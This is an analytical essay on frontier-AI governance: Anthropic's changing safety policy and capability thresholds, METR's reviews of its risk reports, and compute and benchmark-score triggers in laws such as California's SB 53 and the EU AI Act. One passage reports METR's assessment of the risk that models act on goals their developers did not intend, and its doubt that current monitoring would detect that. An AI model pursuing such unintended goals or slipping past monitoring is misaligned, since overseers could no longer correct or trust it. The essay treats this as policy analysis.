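Formally reaching a tier did not guarantee full protection, however. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, which the company had not noticed at the time. Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it took effect, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

### Why the thresholds proved ambiguous

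By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Models had clearly approached the thresholds, but testing methods could not establish whether they had passed them.

Biology is Anthropic's main example. Its models came to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing written tests doesn't establish that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes practical skill that these tests don't measure. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how high the risk was, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

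The same problem arose with the research threshold, AI R&D-4. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the evidence for a related claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the judgment about its abilities was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

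METR (2026) found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests supported it and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field. METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, a danger which a tier that begins at full automation would miss.

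When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached a capability threshold, it generally applied the stricter safeguards. This protects the public from the company's own models, but "we cannot rule it out" gives rivals and governments only a weak reason to act. Anthropic acknowledges that its thresholds did little to build the consensus it had hoped for.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the ladder

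On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which keeps some thresholds but abandons the ladder of rising safety levels.

| Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological risks | Unchanged |
| Safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| A commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready, with exceptions | No such commitment, though the company may choose to pause |
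| Security against theft of model weights by states, as a commitment by Anthropic | The same security, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| At AI R&D-4, an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risk to an acceptable level | At a higher research threshold, a recommendation that developers give a "strong argument" on safety |

Reaching a threshold now has milder consequences for Anthropic. If a model could carry out high-stakes sabotage by manipulating how the company trains or deploys later models, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. At the research threshold, it will pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that it calls ambitious but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, regardless of which tier its models have reached, it also publishes a Risk Report that assesses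 the danger from all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI similarly replaced their AGI clause with a date.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the research threshold meant doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole, which is much harder for a model to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity. The earlier wording could be read either way. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, to request outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. At the start of December 2026, the newest version that Anthropic (2026) listed was 3.4, effective from 8 July.

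Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, has defended it at length. As Williams and Freund summarise the case, the danger from AI depends on every leading developer, so a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one and lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the old promises may also have been impossible to keep. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest security level, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of those levels.

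Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. A law that imposed heavy duties at a capability tier would have the same problem, as would one triggered by AGI. The argument is probably right, but it is an odd defence for the company to offer, since it amounts to admitting that Anthropic might not have judged its own models honestly.

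Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the third because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the Risk Reports for covering models in internal use and explaining decisions to proceed.

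Their remaining worries are serious. A pause would have been a costly and visible signal that the danger was real. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a release would not have the same effect. Other companies may treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

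The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin was blunter. He listed version 3 among several reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is, because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In the exchange that followed, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz credits the company with taking costly stands for safety but still calls it "frustrating" and its safety culture inadequate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August Risk Report, he admits that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, though he notes that the Trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

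The public goals have had some effect too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. The goal was to match the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. That goal is checkable and more useful than an undefined ASL-4. But Anthropic chose the goal and ran the comparison itself, and it would have faced only some embarrassment for falling short.

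Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that outsiders could verify or disprove, which leaves auditors little to check in all such reports. A tier was such a claim, at least in principle, because the model either could or couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job. A long argument that overall risk is "low" contains much more information but is harder to disprove.

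### What METR's reviews could establish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in the February edition. METR reviewed this part of the report in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

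Jurkovic and colleagues could not establish much beyond this. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

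METR had far more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but the uncertainty remained. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Much of the confidential evidence had several reasonable interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Outside readers have even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. A reviewer with access can check whether a company is reporting its evidence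 fairly, but may still be unable to tell from ambiguous evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the research threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the declaration from the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

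A trigger based on a forecast can act before the danger arrives, as a safety rule should. The declaration also fits Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more candid when candour has lighter consequences, because under version 3.0 crossing this threshold committed Anthropic only to pursue goals in its own Roadmap. But securities law may instead have prompted the candour, since a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves out something that matters to investors.

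Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause nine months earlier, so this voluntary pause counts against the fear that it would never slow down without such a commitment. But no capability tier required the pause or determines when it ends, so Amodei can lift it whenever the company considers its safeguards good enough.

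### Laws that rely on the companies' thresholds

Legislators have built on these policies instead of writing capability tiers themselves. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all call on the largest developers to write frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 uses continuous measures to determine which developers must set their own capability thresholds. A developer that meets both a compute threshold and a revenue test must publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it will apply. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about the company's compliance.

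SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into one the state can enforce, and it spares legislators from defining dangerous capabilities, which even developers struggle to do. It also lets safeguards change as testing improves, without a new vote. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum for the thresholds, so California can't penalise a company that writes a lax rule and follows it. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy came with a long public explanation, so a change that large would probably have met the requirement.

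Europe's code requires slightly more. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers for their models, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Regulators can question whether the tiers are adequate, but the company still drafts them.

Anthropic responded to these laws by writing a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations, and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. Calvin objects that Anthropic was the first company to create such an alternative, that the framework is weaker than the RSP, and that it contains no binding provisions on models in internal use. Amodei again cites the need for flexibility. Any careful company would probably do the same, because once the state can fine companies for broken promises, lawyers will advise promising less. Legislators who expected to make the industry's strongest voluntary commitments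 enforceable may find that companies leave those commitments in voluntary policies that the law does not cover.

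## Why do most AI laws count training compute, and what does the count miss?

SB 53 requires some developers to set their own capability thresholds, and uses training compute to determine which developers must do so. New York, Illinois and the EU also count compute, largely because a developer can calculate it from two facts about a training run.

### How to count a training run

For most language models the estimate is

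C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model learns from. When the model reads a token, it does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which makes six in all.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

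6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, gives the same figure. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but only 38 percent of California's. To exceed California's threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

Someone who doesn't know N and D can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, or at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take 100,000 of these chips more than five weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at top speed. The cloud company that rents out the chips can notice a job of that size without seeing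 the developer's code or data.

The formula is only an approximation. In many newer designs each token passes through just part of the model, so N should be the number of parameters each token uses. People also disagree about whether to include fine-tuning and other later work. Heim and Koessler think the exact method hardly matters, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, which soon outweighs any difference between methods. That is true of the industry as a whole, but for a model 3 percent below the threshold, the choice of method could determine whether the law applies.

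### Where the thresholds came from

The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the government about such models, report how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. No known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so the order targeted the next generation of models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after the number had become a convention.

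*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, finds no strong technical basis for the figure and describes how the states converged on it. New York's RAISE Act originally also required that the training compute had cost at least $100 million, and it covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording, which Illinois then matched. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

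Bills in Congress use more varied triggers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, based coverage on how much a developer spends on AI research and development.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked |
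| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption the developer may rebut | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (US House), as introduced | Substantial spending on AI research and development | Proposed, since revised |
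| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | Release of an advanced model, which would need prior approval | Proposed |
| California AB 1 | 10^25 FLOP | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 FLOP | Leaked draft |

### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The EU uses its compute threshold differently from California. The AI Act applies its heavier duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On its own, this definition would be a stage trigger, and it would be hard to decide which models had reached the stage. Article 51 makes the definition workable by presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

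A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold, or is going to, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Crossing the threshold therefore leaves the developer to show why these duties shouldn't apply. SB 53 doesn't allow evidence about risk to override the compute count, so Heron stays outside that law, while in Europe it is covered unless its developer persuades the Commission.

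That case gets easier to make as a model ages. Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced models" as a group that changes over time, since the Act names no date. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, it could hardly have claimed that the model was well behind the leaders, but a company that released an identical model today would have a good argument. However, a model can fall behind its rivals without becoming less dangerous. If the best models of 2024 had been able to guide an attacker through making a pathogen, a model of the same ability in 2026 could do so too, and its developer could still point to better ones. The Commission would have to insist on evidence about the risk itself rather than accept a ranking.

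The Act won't take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

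### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's defence starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors when they predict text. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk because they are more useful to attackers and people rely on them for more important work.

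Training compute is only loosely related to capability, and capability is only loosely related to risk. Some abilities get worse with scale before they get better, and others seem to appear all at once. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, neither of which depends on how the developer trained it. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

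They still prefer training compute for deciding which models to examine more closely. It is easy to calculate, and it is available early enough for a developer to tighten security before training starts. It also rises with spending. At 2024 prices, and assuming cheap chip rental, they estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million. A high threshold therefore leaves out university groups and small companies without a separate exemption.

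They conclude that the cruder the proxy, the lighter the duty it should trigger. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. Crossing the threshold may also justify some precautions, such as better security, as long as the developer can drop them if the tests find nothing. Costly safeguards should depend on the test results. Similarly, when the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, it first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full assessment only if it does. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, took the same view in its comments on California's draft report, calling compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and evaluations a promising complement.

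In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned whether a rule should depend on the cost and number of computations when the state could evaluate a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written a month later, argues that somebody would still have to choose which systems to evaluate. Without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, and start-ups would suffer most. Other filters have their own problems. For example, nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10^26 computations.

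I find no good answer to Transformer's point in the objections that follow, which are mostly about where the filter leaks.

Under the rule of proportion, however, a filter that counts operations can justify only light duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Requiring government approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would take better evidence about the model.

### What a fixed line means after three years

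Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from about a decade of language models, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If the halving time is h months, performance that once took 10^26 FLOP will take, after t months,

C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/h)

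Three years is about the age of the 10^26 figure, so t = 36 gives an idea of how far its meaning has moved.

| Halving time | Compute needed after three years | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 147 times |
| 8 months | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 23 times |
| 14 months | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 times |

On the middle estimate, a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using a run that falls below even the EU's threshold. On the slowest estimate, the run would be above the EU's threshold but well below California's. Heim and Koessler also cite a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years for AI chips. With both trends, an ability that cost $70 million to train would cost a little over $1 million three years later.

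These estimates measure how well models predict text, which is quite different from how much they could help an attacker. Comparing two well-known models suggests a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released 21 months later, used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total, and V3 scored higher on standard tests. That is equivalent to halving the compute about every eight months. One pair is weak evidence, especially since DeepSeek could train V3 on text that earlier models had written.

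Despite these savings, leading developers have increased the training compute of their largest models about fourfold a year, or 64-fold over three years. In 2023, every known model was below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. By February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 had passed it, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

So the compute threshold is now too low to single out the most advanced models, and it also misses some models with the abilities it once indicated. Which error matters more depends on the law's purpose. Legislators who fear abilities that nobody has seen yet should raise the threshold as the frontier moves, because those abilities will probably appear first in the largest models. But a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, takes less compute to reach every year, so legislators who fear that should lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that the right direction is not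 obvious, and add that a regulator might reasonably raise the threshold if experience shows that the models just above it are harmless.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 critique, treats this as a reason to give up on compute thresholds for regulating models. If the threshold rises with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If it stays fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry. The critique also compares AI rules with US banking law, which supervises banks more closely as they grow. Banks generally want to grow anyway, but AI developers already want to spend less on compute, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so.

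Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms are natural progress, not evasion, and that a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. This is a fair defence of the developers' motives but a weaker defence of the threshold, because a dangerous model below the line is equally dangerous whether its developer was dodging the law or just good at engineering. The critique's dilemma is a serious problem for any law in which a single number triggers every duty. It is much less serious for a filter that leads only to a notification and some tests, since a mistake in either direction then has smaller consequences.

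### Computation spent on answers

More computation now makes a model more capable after training as well as during it. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and some systems make many attempts and choose the best. The laws that set compute thresholds do not count this additional computation.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training takes about six per token because it must also adjust the parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, generation takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and one that follows 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much. Even so, the model would have to generate 47 trillion tokens to use as much computation as its training did. A user can therefore pay for much more reasoning on a hard problem while using only a tiny fraction of the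 computation used in training.

*Beyond Training* illustrates how far this could shift the threshold. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or try repeatedly. That hundredfold reduction is only illustrative. But DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests in January 2025, although V3 was trained with only a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

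The cost of long reasoning does little to prevent catastrophic misuse, because someone designing a weapon may need only a few good answers and can afford to pay for them. Cost does more to limit ordinary misuse, since long reasoning is expensive when millions of people use a model.

Heim and Koessler have a partial answer. They reviewed estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as five to 20 times more training compute would, though fine-tuning typically used only around 1 percent of the original compute. They expected these improvements to help large models at least as much as small ones, so compute would still rank models roughly in the right order. They suggested that regulators leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten, setting the threshold at 10^25 if a dangerous ability is likely to appear at 10^26. They wrote this before reasoning models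 were common, and a hundredfold gain would be ten times larger than the margin allows.

Including the computation spent on answers in the threshold is difficult. Training compute is fixed when training ends, but the computation spent on an answer depends on who is asking and how much they will pay, so the same model could be above a combined threshold for one customer and below it for another. A regulator could instead test each model with as much reasoning time as a determined attacker could afford, but that test would measure capability rather than compute.

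### Small models with one dangerous skill

A specialised model can be dangerous with far less compute than a general-purpose one. The usual example is biology, where Heim and Koessler distinguish general language models trained on a lot of biological data from specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The specialised tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do.

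Biden's order tried to address this with a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models. By July 2024 one model was estimated to have crossed it. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the idea made sense. Data quality matters much more for specialised biological tools than for general models, and researchers have not established that danger grows with compute in the same way. A threshold low enough to cover these tools would also bring in a large number of developers, many of them academic laboratories.

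The current state laws have no separate biological threshold, and lowering their main threshold would not fill the gap. SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, so neither would cover a specialised biological tool, however much compute it used. A legislature worried about these tools needs a rule about biological design software or about the laboratories that make DNA to order. Heim and Koessler make a similar point about discrimination and copyright, which they would regulate without a compute threshold.

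### How many models are over the line

A compute threshold is a useful filter only if most models fall below it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models, such as widely used, highly cited or record-setting ones, will exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
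| Median: recent trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI counts each large training run once, so fine-tuned versions don't add to the total. A law that treated every version as a separate model would cover many more models. The projections also leave out obscure models, which matters most for thresholds far below the frontier. In 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI considered only 156 of them notable.

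By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and another 22 that might be above it. They came from about a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral. Only two of the 33, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude was speculative.

The projections are hard to check against 2026 because many developers no longer publish the numbers used in the formula. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that used 10^25 FLOP could easily appear as 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. Developers can still tell whether a law applies to them because they know their own totals, but the public cannot draw up a reliable list of those covered.

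The median projection assumes that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok 3, that would put the largest run at nearly 7 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. A figure quoted that month for leading models was about 10^27 FLOP. If that figure is right, the largest runs have grown more slowly than the median projection assumed, and there are probably fewer than 30 models above 10^26 FLOP. But it is a round number from a political argument, so this rough check isn't conclusive. Even in the conservative scenario, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows sixfold by 2030.

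### Is 10^25 still the frontier?

The political argument began on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Some critics wanted stricter rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today.

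David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft for covering too much. The day after the leak, he asked on X, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

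Sacks is right on the narrow question. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If leading models now use about 10^27, the equivalent range is 10^26 to 10^27, and California's threshold is roughly where the EU's was two years ago relative to the frontier. A threshold of 10^25 now also covers models below that range, which Heim and Koessler considered a very cautious choice.

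Models trained with 10^25 FLOP are not necessarily harmless. By the middle estimate of algorithmic progress, such a model trained today performs about as well as a 2023 model trained with more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have, which is better than anything that existed when Biden signed his order. Either the models the order targeted turned out not to need watching, or models at 10^25 deserve some attention now. Heim and Koessler say a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society adapts too slowly to what the models can do.

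The strength of Sacks's concern about start-ups depends on whether the law considers company size as well as compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes an earlier policy framework in which Anthropic combined the 10^25 threshold with a size test, covering only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. A start-up that spent $7 million on a 10^25 training run would be far below both figures. Few small companies would have to comply if the final bill included that test, but Sacks's objection would be strong if it did not.

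## Could evaluation scores be the trigger?

Tests measure what a model can do, so they can identify capable models that a compute threshold misses. One example is Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. By the formula in the previous section, Alibaba would have had to train it on more than 550 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's threshold, about 35 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet in September 2026 the Qwen model scored 145 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while Grok 3, the first model known to have passed California's threshold, scored 139.

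A score trigger of 140 would cover the Qwen model but not Grok 3. It would also cover models that developers make by shrinking a larger one, for example by distillation or by deleting parameters that contribute little. The Center for Data Innovation points out that such models keep much of the original's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. And anyone with access to a released model can test it, whereas many developers no longer publish the figures outsiders need to calculate compute.

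### Three kinds of score

The simplest score is the percentage of questions a model gets right on a single benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. The draft ban described earlier uses this kind of score, with a limit of 86 percent on MMLU. But any one benchmark covers a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off in writing a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test separates models near that level very well but gives almost no information about the rest. Spreading out the difficulty widens the range but leaves so few questions at each level that the results are noisy. Chance also affects scores. If Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, gets 80 percent on a test of 200 questions, the margin of error is between five and six percentage points either way.

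The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the limited range by combining 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core of the model:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML (machine-learning programming) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with a capability of 140 should get 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59 percent and 72 percent.

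The method estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit all the known results. Models scored on several tests link those tests to one another. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 results from 179 models. They admit that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, but defend it because the resulting rankings match experts' impressions.

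The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

METR's time horizon has more intuitive units. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, asked how long a task takes a skilled person and whether an AI can do it. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In one common form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

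p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The fit gives the steepness β and the horizon h. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50 percent time horizon. If Heron has a horizon of four hours and a steepness of 0.6, it should succeed at 65 percent of two-hour tasks and 35 percent of eight-hour ones.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the time the AI spends on it, which is usually several times shorter than a person would need. The AI's chance of success also varies across tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

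A legislature would have to justify using a 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent, Heron's horizon falls from four hours to about 48 minutes. The lower rate makes sense for computer break-ins, because an attacker can see which attempts worked and only needs one. The higher rate makes sense if the concern is AI systems that run unattended for weeks, because a single mistake may end the project. But estimates of the 80 percent horizon are less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are off by an order of magnitude, because METR's model ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

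### A cut-off inside the margin of error

Suppose a law had imposed duties on every model with an ECI score above 162 on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI's data for that day give each model a score and a 90 percent interval, the range that probably contains its true score. Four models have intervals that include 162. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that assumes the errors are normally distributed.

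| Model | Score | 90 percent interval | Chance of being above 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 29% |

A regulator that used the central score would cover Claude Fable 5 and none of the others, with about a 40 percent chance of being wrong about Fable 5 alone. OpenAI and Anthropic could each correctly argue that the data do not distinguish between these models.

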